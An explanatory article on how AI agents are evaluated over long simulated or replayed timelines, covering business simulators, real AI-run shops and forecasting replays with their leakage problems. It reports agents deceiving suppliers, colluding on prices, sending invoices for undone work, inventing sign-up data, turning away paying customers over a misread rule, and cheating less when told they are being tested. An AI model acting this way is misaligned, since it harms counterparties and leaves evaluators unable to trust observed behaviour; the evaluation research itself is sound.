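An evaluator who tells an agent that a week has passed must first decide what happened during that week. This is easy when the agent is waiting for an app review, because the verdict hardly depends on what the agent does in the meantime. It is harder when the agent runs a shop, because sales depend on the agent's decisions, so a person or a program has to work out how the simulated world responds to them.

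At first, people supplied the environment's responses by hand. In early 2023, ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could look after itself online, for example by getting money or hiring people. The model couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its steps and typed back the results. A person can respond sensibly to nearly anything an agent tries, but people are slow and inconsistent, and may give unintentional hints. At five minutes per simulated day, a year-long run would take about 30 hours of a person's time.

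### What the simulator has to supply

Most simulators now leave this work to a program, which stores the state of the simulated world and updates it at each step:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

Here sₜ is the state on day t, aₜ is what the agent did that day, εₜ is chance, and f is the set of rules. Part of the state, such as each customer's satisfaction, is hidden from the agent. The agent sees only reports that the program derives from the state, such as yesterday's sales.

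The state can also hold things that haven't taken effect yet, such as a delivery due on Thursday or a customer's growing annoyance, which is how a simulator produces delays. Chance and hidden information make the task harder. Without chance, one trial of each price would be enough to find the best one, and an agent that could see the whole state could calculate the best price without any trials.

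The simulator also needs a final score, usually the bank balance, and the evaluator has to measure it late enough to include the delayed effects of the agent's decisions. If the evaluator scores an agent a week after it raises its prices, the score includes the extra revenue but not the loss of customers who leave the following month.

### A year with a vending machine

The best-known simulator of this kind is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs. It gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent looks for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Each tool use moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also wait for the next morning, when it learns what it sold and receives its email.

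For each product, GPT-4o generates three numbers once: a reference price, a normal level of daily sales, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. The program uses these numbers and the current price to calculate daily sales, then adjusts the result for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds noise. For example, a drink might have a reference price of $2, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.50, the price is 25% above the reference, so sales fall by 37.5% to 6.25 a day, and daily revenue falls from $20 to about $15.60.

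That drop shows up the next morning, and sales recover as soon as the agent lowers the price again, because the formula doesn't take past prices into account. Pricing in the original Vending-Bench therefore gets fast, noisy feedback. The delays come from the suppliers, whose goods take a few days to arrive.

One run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke down because of this delay. The agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, concluded that the business had collapsed, and announced its closure by email. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Over five runs, the model averaged a net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so lack of memory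 probably wasn't the cause.

The second version adds more setbacks. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Each run lasts a full simulated year, and only the bank balance counts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by its predecessor, Opus 5. The gap between the two Opus models is smaller than the ±$2,094 on Opus 5's score, so it may be due to chance.

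### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a world where more of the consequences are delayed. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash the company holds after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

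The agent can take any number of steps each week. It acts by writing Python code that calls 34 tools and queries a database of 19 tables. At the start of each week, the scaffold clears the agent's context except for its instructions and a memory file that the agent edits.

There are 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a budget, a minimum quality standard and a sensitivity to price. The simulator draws these values at random around what is typical for the group. The agent can't see them. It has to infer them from subscriptions, cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network, and it has to pay for market research to discover some of the groups. The world also changes by itself. Competitors raise customers' expectations, the economy goes through cycles, and the agent receives the economic figures late.

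In simplified form, the company's cash follows the equation

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + income from in-app adverts − costs

Money spent on servers, computing, customer support, product development, advertising and research leaves the account immediately. Subscription payments arrive only on each customer's billing day, about once a month, and it is uncertain how long research projects will take to improve the product. Investment therefore looks like failure at first. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million.

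Chen and colleagues contrast this curve with the same model's steadier growth in Vending-Bench 2, from $500 to about $5,700. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the Vending-Bench curve averages five runs, which smooths out the ups and downs, while the CEO-Bench curve shows a single run. The early dip in the CEO-Bench curve does result from the benchmark's design, though.

### Following one price rise

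Suppose the agent raises the price of a plan from $25 to $30. The simulator passes the change on in several steps.

1. Each customer's required quality goes up, because people who pay more expect more. The product hasn't changed, so the customer's surplus (the quality they experience minus the quality they require) shrinks on the same day.
2. On the next billing day, the customer compares all the plans on offer and takes the one with the largest surplus. If no plan is good enough for its price, the customer cancels. Billing days differ between customers, so these cancellations are spread over a month.
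3. Satisfaction follows more slowly, as a moving average of the daily surplus: new satisfaction = λ × old satisfaction + (1 − λ) × today's surplus.
4. Dissatisfied customers raise more support issues, and unresolved issues lower the quality they experience. Some customers who accepted the new price at first leave at a later renewal.
5. Dissatisfaction and cancellations damage the company's reputation in that customer group and, to a lesser extent, in related groups. A worse reputation brings in fewer new customers.

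The moving average can hide the damage at first. If λ is 0.9 and the price rise takes a customer's surplus from 2 to −1, satisfaction stays positive for ten days and turns negative on the 11th. The simulator makes departures more damaging to the reputation when the customer is very unhappy, so a customer who cancels in the first week does less harm than one who cancels in the fourth.

Suppose the company has 300 customers on the plan, and each month 30 leave for unrelated reasons and 30 join. The price rise drives away another tenth of the customers in the first month. After that, a tenth still leave each month, but the weaker reputation cuts the number who join from 30 to 15.

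| Month | Paying customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 300 | $7,500 |
| 1 | 270 | $8,100 |
| 2 | 258 | $7,740 |
| 3 | 247 | $7,416 |
| 6 | 221 | $6,626 |

An agent running a simulated company might make a decision that looks like a success for two months but, by the end of the fifth, has lost the company more money than it brought in. A competitor may also have launched a better product in that time, so the agent can't easily tell whether its own decision or the competitor's product drove customers away. An evaluator who stopped the run after two months would reward the agent for a bad decision.

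### What the CEO-Bench scores show

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only three models finished above $1 million in any run.

| | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
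| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The other 12 models never finished with more than about $75,000. Ranking models by their best run favors erratic ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, even though every run used the same random seed. A shared seed makes the comparison fairer because all the models face the same market, but it also means the table covers only one simulated market.

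No model beat the rule-based program, which fixes its prices, spends set amounts on development and advertising for one customer group, and adjusts its server capacity to demand. It never negotiates, does market research or reads social media. The program had two advantages over the models, however. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it over the full 500 days, with the same seed they used for the models, and reported the best. The program also puts its advertising in the most effective channel according to the simulator's own table, which the agents can't see. The result shows that a steady, simple plan can make a lot of money in this world, but not that a simple program would have found that plan under the conditions the agents faced. A fairer test would choose the program's settings in one simulated market and run it in others.

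The published scores have also changed. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, reported a best result of $47.1 million for Fable 5 across two runs, neither of which went bankrupt. The later paper's best result for the same model is $12.6 million across three runs. The June runs can't be among those three, so Chen and colleagues must have rerun the model, probably on a revised simulator. Anyone who quotes a CEO-Bench score should say which version it comes from. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than any in the paper's table.

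The scaffold made a large difference too. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own minimal scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both took far fewer steps per simulated day in the commercial scaffolds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instructions in those scaffolds, which were written for software engineering, are the cause.

They also tried a 50-day version, and no model they tested finished above its starting cash. They conclude that models are weak even at managing towards a short-term goal, but without a known strategy that makes a profit in 50 days, the result could come from the length of the test as much as from the agents. Fifty days is little more than one billing cycle after the first customers arrive, and Fable 5's best long run had a large loss at day 30.

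A cash score also gives no credit for customers who remain at the end of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 had lost all of its customers around the middle of its best run. Both still count among the three successes because they kept the money they had made. A real company with $11 million and no customers would be in serious trouble, but the simulation ends on day 500 and nothing after that counts. Evaluators could reduce the incentive to run the business down by giving some credit for remaining subscriptions, or by not telling the agent when the run ends.

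### Fixed rules or a language model

A business simulation needs suppliers that answer emails and haggle, as well as customers that buy things. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information from the web about real wholesalers. This lets the agent ask a supplier anything in its own words and get a plausible answer. But the language model also determines what the supplier agrees to, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier "can reward agent's unrealistic verbal promises". An agent might get a large discount by promising to order thousands of cans a month that it can't sell. A real wholesaler would want a contract or a deposit, and would remember if the agent didn't place the orders.

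The tougher suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 partly address this objection, though Andon Labs introduced them before CEO-Bench appeared. They overcharge and bargain hard, which makes it harder to get a good price just by asking. The weakness remains, because a language model playing a hostile supplier can still give in to a good enough story.

Andon Labs found that all three new models in its September runs deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If simulated suppliers rarely check, refuse further business or sue, this behaviour raises the score. The bank balance then reflects both business skill and deception that would fail in a real market, so the score overstates what the agent could earn honestly.

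CEO-Bench avoids most of this by using rules to decide nearly everything that involves money. Its large business customers negotiate, but a formula sets their offers. Each customer has a maximum price, which depends on the product's quality, and its counter-offers approach that maximum round by round. For example, if the maximum is $100 and the first counter-offer is $60, halving the remaining gap each round gives offers of $80, $90 and $95. No promise can raise the price above $100, and a customer who has negotiated for too many rounds stops replying. Replies take a random number of days, so holding out for a higher price also takes more time.

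Even CEO-Bench needs a judgement about language in one place, the agent's social media posts. The simulator scores each customer group's reaction to a post between −1 and 1, and the score affects how many new customers arrive. The simulator caps that effect, so a highly manipulative post can't make the company rich. This seems a good general design for simulators that need free-form conversation. A language model can write the messages and interpret what the agent says, while ordinary code sets prices, stock and deadlines and enforces limits.

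One drawback of fixed rules is that they only cover actions the designers thought of. CEO-Bench reduces its product to a number for quality, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for new features, so an agent gets no credit for a brilliant product idea. The benchmark also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. Another drawback is that an agent can work out fixed rules by experiment, or read them if the designers have published them.

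Other agents can also simulate part of the outside world. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. These competitors adapt in ways no formula would. But an agent's score depends on who else is playing, so a result from August isn't comparable with one from December against stronger opponents.

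### Comparing the simulation with real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs followed the original simulation with a real shop. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers on Slack.

Much of the trouble came from the agent's conversations with customers. Staff persuaded it to hand out discount codes and even free items. One asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent ended up selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When another customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

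The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed most of this, because it simulates customers with a formula and they never ask for discounts. An agent inclined to grant every request would have scored as well as one inclined to refuse. This omission makes agents look better than they are, and running the simulation for longer or more often wouldn't have exposed it.

One kind of failure did occur in both the simulation and the real shop. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost track of what was happening and wrote to the FBI. In the real shop, Sonnet 3.7 claimed for a while to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer, and contacted Anthropic's security staff when people told it otherwise. The simulation correctly showed that agents could behave strangely over long runs, but not how often they would.

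Andon Labs then used what it learned from real machines to make Vending-Bench 2 messier. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The company has since moved on to larger premises. *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of an interview with the founders, describes Luna, a physical store in San Francisco run by an AI. Another site is a café in Stockholm, where Gemini lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

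The evidence so far is not enough to tell whether agents that score better in the simulation also do better in real shops. Futurism contrasts Claude Opus 4.6's strong result in Vending-Bench 2 with a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where an earlier AI manager bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and spent all of its $1,000. But these were different models, so the contrast may only show that models improved. Changes to the scaffold also complicate the comparison. IntuitionLabs notes that discounts in Anthropic's shop fell after a second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, began to supervise the first.

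In the most recent real-world test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three current models each started five online businesses of their own invention, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help.

| | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
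| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Vending-Bench 2 and the three-day real test put the two models in the same order, but this is weak evidence that the simulation predicts real results. An earlier version of GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, and Fable 5.2 ranks 12th. Astra came first in the real test because it spent the least and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more on advertising than it earned. Three days is too short for a score based on profit. Costs come before revenue in a real business, as they do in CEO-Bench, so an early cut-off favours the agent that does least. Also, only these two models have scores in both tests, so the orders would match half the time by chance.

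Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break. A simulated calendar tends to hide this behavior. In Vending-Bench, waiting moves the clock to the next morning and brings a report on the day's sales, so an agent can't easily lose two days of business in one decision.

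### Agents that recognise the simulation

An agent may also work out that its customers and suppliers aren't real. The clearest case from a business simulation involves Claude Fable 5.2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Andon Labs, the model recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

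This knowledge should have been an advantage, but Fable 5.2 used it badly. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. It treated customer complaints as tests and doubted that the people it dealt with were real. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly. 新智元 points out that some of these suspicions were justified, because the benchmark includes suppliers who cheat. The model's 12th place may therefore understate how well it would run a real vending machine, but the ranking could be accurate if it would be just as suspicious of real suppliers.

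Even a model that had never read the paper would have plenty of clues that its world is simulated. The agent reads in its instructions that it will be judged on its bank balance after a year. Its inbox updates only at night, so suppliers' replies always arrive in the morning, however difficult the question. The date jumps ahead whenever the agent decides to wait. The agent can also search the internet for suppliers, and if those searches reach the live web, the newest pages will stay close to the real date while the simulated year passes.

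In CEO-Bench the agent moves time forward by calling a function named `next_week`, so almost no model could mistake the task for a real job. As with the App Store agent, this does little to weaken a test of ability, because an agent that knows the company is imaginary still has to find a profitable strategy. A high score is still good evidence that the agent can handle the simulation's rules, but a low score is harder to interpret, as Fable 5.2's caution shows.

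Conduct is harder to judge in a simulation, because how an agent treats suppliers it believes to be fictional may not be a good guide to how it would treat real ones. It might lie more freely because nobody gets hurt, or behave unusually well because it suspects that evaluators are watching. The best evidence for the second possibility comes from outside business simulations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot task, which offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%.

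This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, one sentence changed the result by a factor of five, which is a large effect. If an agent gets the same message from a business simulation's jumping dates and overnight replies, it could look far more honest than it would be in a real shop.

Developers have started to measure how often models notice tests, but it is harder to measure how noticing changes what the models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts scored at least six out of ten for the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

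AI agents also act deceptively outside simulations. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices worth $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and in Andon Labs' test with real businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable 5.2 refused to invent one. These cases are a reason to take lies told to simulated suppliers seriously. But they involve different models in different situations, so they don't show how much any one model's behavior changes when the people are real.

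To estimate the effect, evaluators can copy peralice's method and run the same simulated business with and without a statement that it is a test, then compare how often the agent deceives its suppliers. If the rates match, either knowing about the test doesn't change the agent's behavior or the agent had already guessed. Its notes may show which. Evaluators can also remove some of the clues by varying how long suppliers take to reply and matching web search results to the simulated date. ZenML describes a more ambitious approach at Andon Labs, which copies the state of a real business into a simulation and continues from there. The agent inherits the business's real history of orders, complaints and messages, and evaluators can rerun the same moment as often as they like.

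## Replaying recorded events

An evaluator can test an agent on real events without the wait by showing it past events in their original order. Traders have long tested strategies on old prices this way, which they call backtesting. In a simulator, by contrast, the designers have to invent the customers, competitors and economy.

A replay takes four steps:

1. Choose a period after the model's training cutoff, the date on which its training data end, so that the model can't remember what happened.
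2. For each date in the period, collect what people could have known at the time, such as news articles and prices, and freeze it.
3. Release this material one day at a time, and let the agent respond to each day before it sees the next.
4. Score the agent's answers against what happened.

The agent never waits for events, so a run takes only as long as the agent's own work. At ten seconds a step, an agent that takes 3,700 steps gets through three months of recorded events in about ten hours.

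### Three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to agents that had to forecast events. On the first simulated day, 24 December 2025, the agent gets 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. It can search about 7.1 million older articles, and another 244,000 arrive during the simulation. The environment requires only two actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day. The agent decides which questions to work on and when to revise its answers. The simulated date doesn't change until the agent moves to the next day, so the test doesn't measure speed.

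For each question, the agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability. The score is

1 − Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the true answer even if the agent didn't name it. A confident correct forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and a confident wrong one scores −1. Suppose an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 15% chance of winning the Super Bowl and three other teams 55%, 20% and 10%. Seattle won, but the agent scores −0.075, slightly worse than if it had made no forecast.

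The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, put the right answer first on 25% of the questions. Many of the others scored below zero overall. The conference version of *FutureSim* describes many agents as worse calibrated than a constant predictor, which gives the same forecast every time.

The 25% is hard to interpret because the agents had to think of the possible answers themselves and some of the events were unforeseeable. For 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four leading models gave the right answer. The only human comparison is with the prediction market Polymarket, on questions it also covered. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and well behind it on the Grammy awards.

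Goel and colleagues also changed how GPT-5.5 received the news.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Questions right |
|---|---|
| News day by day, with forecasts revised as it arrived | 24.8% |
| No news after the first day | 17.9% |
| All news up to the day before the answer, one question at a time | 31.2% |

Fresh news improved the agent's results by about seven percentage points. The agent did better still when it handled each question separately, so managing hundreds of forecasts over three months hurt its performance. A test that asked each question once would have missed this weakness. However, the separate forecasts didn't score much better on the formula above, because the agent divided its probabilities poorly.

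In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made their forecasts on the first day and then skipped to the end of the three months, so the researchers added instructions to keep updating. In another experiment, five agents started with the weakest agent's forecasts. None of them got its score back to zero by the end, although feedback from the environment repeatedly showed that they were losing points.

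### Judging research ideas

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to predicting which scientific ideas will prove important, a question that normally takes years to answer. They froze the evidence at January 2025 for most models and collected the outcomes that autumn. In one task, the model sees the titles, abstracts and authors of four papers from the same conference and predicts which will attract the most citations. In others, it predicts which papers will win awards, what a professor will work on next, and how well AI models will score on benchmarks. Each task needs only one forecast, so *Proof of Time* tests judgement but not whether an agent revises its views.

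The researchers compared models that answered directly with agents that could search the frozen files. Searching raised accuracy on citations by about ten percentage points and made little difference on awards. Longer runs also helped, with Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy rising from 27% with a limit of 15 messages to 56% with a limit of 50.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that citations and awards are imperfect measures of an idea's quality. The citation counts cover only the first months after publication, so they are an early indicator of importance and miss ideas that take a decade to catch on. The freeze may also be incomplete. According to the paper, the evidence includes older papers' citation counts as of October 2025. If so, the files show which authors and topics gained attention after the cutoff.

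### Why a trader can be replayed and a shop can't

In a replay, unlike in a simulator, the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting because a forecast doesn't change the event. A replay can also score actions that are too small to have changed the recorded events.

Suppose a trading agent buys $10,000 of a stock that changes hands at a rate of $500 million a day. The order is 0.002% of the day's trading, so the recorded price is almost exactly what the agent would have paid. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, adds a charge for the small effect that remains: the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily volume. With a volatility of 2%, the charge is

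2% × √0.00002 ≈ 0.009%

or about 90 cents. Wang limits orders to 1% of daily volume, where the charge would be 0.2%, or $10,000 on a $5 million order. If a fund bought half the day's volume, other traders would react, and the recorded prices would be a poor guide to what it would have paid.

Suppose a shop sold 40 mugs last week at $10 each, and an agent replaying that week raises the price to $12. The record doesn't show how many customers would have paid $12, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent made a good decision. Revenue would rise from $400 to $480 if all 40 customers still bought a mug, but fall to $336 if the higher price drove away 30% of them. A replay that kept sales fixed at 40 mugs would reward every price increase, even one to $1,000 a mug.

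An evaluator with a shop's sales records can ask an agent to forecast sales at the price the shop charged, then compare the forecast with the recorded sales. Testing the agent's own pricing requires a simulator that responds to its actions, because the records don't show how customers would have reacted to a different price. If the shop had varied its prices at random, the records would be more useful, but only for the prices it had tried.

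The same limit applies to conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if another event occurred. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, using the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The historical record shows only what followed the actual result. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) proposes using a simulated world, which can be restarted from the same point many times.

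### What the model remembers

Even in a replay where the agent only makes forecasts, information from after the simulated date can reach it. This problem, called look-ahead leakage, usually makes the agent look better than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several routes for leakage, including the model's training data, the search engine and the choice of questions.

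Training data can have a large effect on results. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it market data, how individual stocks had moved in 20-day periods of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), the same model was given only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates of an earnings announcement. It correctly predicted the direction of the price move for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. A Gemini-based agent with access to the stocks' names earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement after it.

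Leakage affects some uses more than others. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that after the model's training cutoff, trading agents lose 51% to 62% of their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, but it describes the bias in news-based forecasts of returns as modest.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift in the forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error.

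To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. The copy trained with the outcomes forecast better, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question. The advantage was largest on the questions where the other copy did worst.

Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff, but this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones. Those models couldn't have memorised the answers, but they knew more about the world close to their cutoffs. The check can also miss leakage. In *Proof of Time*, seven of 11 models predicted awards better after the cutoff than before, but the two sets of papers differed,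 so this isn't evidence that the earlier results were free of leakage.

A sudden drop in scores exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's scores with forecasts that related models had made in real time, and found such a drop in December 2025. FutureSim's first questions resolve in January 2026, which leaves little margin for GPT-5.5, the agent that came first. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months, because models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoffs. But Zhang and Stadie's results fit a December cutoff for GPT-5.5, so any leakage into FutureSim is probably small.

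Telling the model to forget the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models couldn't reliably ignore outcomes they knew. Hiding names and dates reduces recall, and Wang runs each test with and without names and dates to see how much they matter.

### What a search engine gives away

An agent that searches the live web can find the answer even if it wasn't in the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 old forecasting questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

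The researchers then measured how these leaks affected forecasts, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly. It also scored 0.24 without search, so all of the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. The average effect would be smaller across questions that weren't selected for having leaks.

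Many of the leaks came from pages that had changed since their original date. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had no later information in its own text, but a sidebar mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A page can also leak an outcome by not mentioning an event. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, there probably wasn't one.

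The ranking of search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves do not. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Few people outside the field had heard of the institute then, but the ranking reflects what people later found interesting.

Ma and colleagues measured how much a second filter helps. In one condition, they limited search results by date. In another, a separate model also removed pages whose contents seemed to come from after the cutoff. Scores are out of 100.

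| | No search | Date and content filters | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |

Across four models, the content filter lowered scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst, so a careless filter could affect scores more than the choice of model. Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because the filter kept only about 40% of the results and also removed harmless pages, such as schedules of future events. In the main benchmark, 1.37% of the results that passed the filter still contained later facts.

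The safest source is a copy of the web made at the time. Goel and colleagues tried the search service Brave and asked for pages up to 30 January, but it returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medallists of a ski race held on 8 February. They switched to news articles that the Common Crawl project had saved as they appeared, and blocked the agents' access to the internet. Restricting agents to saved news can make them look slightly worse than they are. GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal's election lagged a little behind Polymarket's, which the researchers attribute partly to the lack of social media posts.

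It is better to keep the original versions of edited pages than to delete those pages. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original may have suggested the wrong answer, and a forecaster at the time would have read it. Financial records are also revised. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases hold only the corrected figures.

The replay's code can also leak future information. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a stock after good news about the company and betting against it after bad news. When the code matched headlines to prices by date, it allowed trades at the 4 p.m. closing price on news that came out that evening, and the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the code used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067%.

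To check whether a replay leaks future data to the model, Wang replaces everything after a chosen day with random data and runs the replay again with the model's recorded replies. If anything the model saw up to that day changes, future data has leaked. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught all of them when the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded. When the days were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

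### Questions that contain their own answers

Choosing forecasting questions because they have already resolved can give away their answers. Suppose an evaluator collects questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. A "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2036, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. Evaluators can avoid this by using only questions that would be settled by the test date whatever the answer.

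Writing questions from old news creates a similar bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would ask that in advance, so a reader can guess that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

FutureSim's questions also come from news articles, though their open-ended answers are harder to guess. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points because it often predicted that nothing would happen, for example "no new appointment". In real life that is often a sensible forecast, but it is usually wrong on questions written from reports of appointments. Part of DeepSeek's low score may therefore come from how the researchers wrote the questions.

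Sometimes the answer is available before the replay begins. One candidate question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States in April 2026, after measles outbreaks. The agency named Mexico in January, but GPT-5.5 could work out the answer from reports published in November, so Goel and colleagues dropped the question. They started with more than 10,000 articles and ended up with 330 questions.

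### How replays expire

A replay works only for models whose training data ends before the events. FutureSim has 122 questions that resolve in January 2026, 92 in February and 116 in March. GPT-5.6 Luna has a February 2026 cutoff, so at most the 116 March questions have outcomes it could not have seen in training. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a June 2026 cutoff, so it could have seen the outcome of every question.

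*Proof of Time* may also test a model on outcomes that were in its training data. GPT-5.2's training data run to the end of August 2025, so Ye and colleagues moved the evidence date from January to September. Two of the three conferences in the test had already taken place by then, and GPT-5.2's training data may include their papers and award lists.

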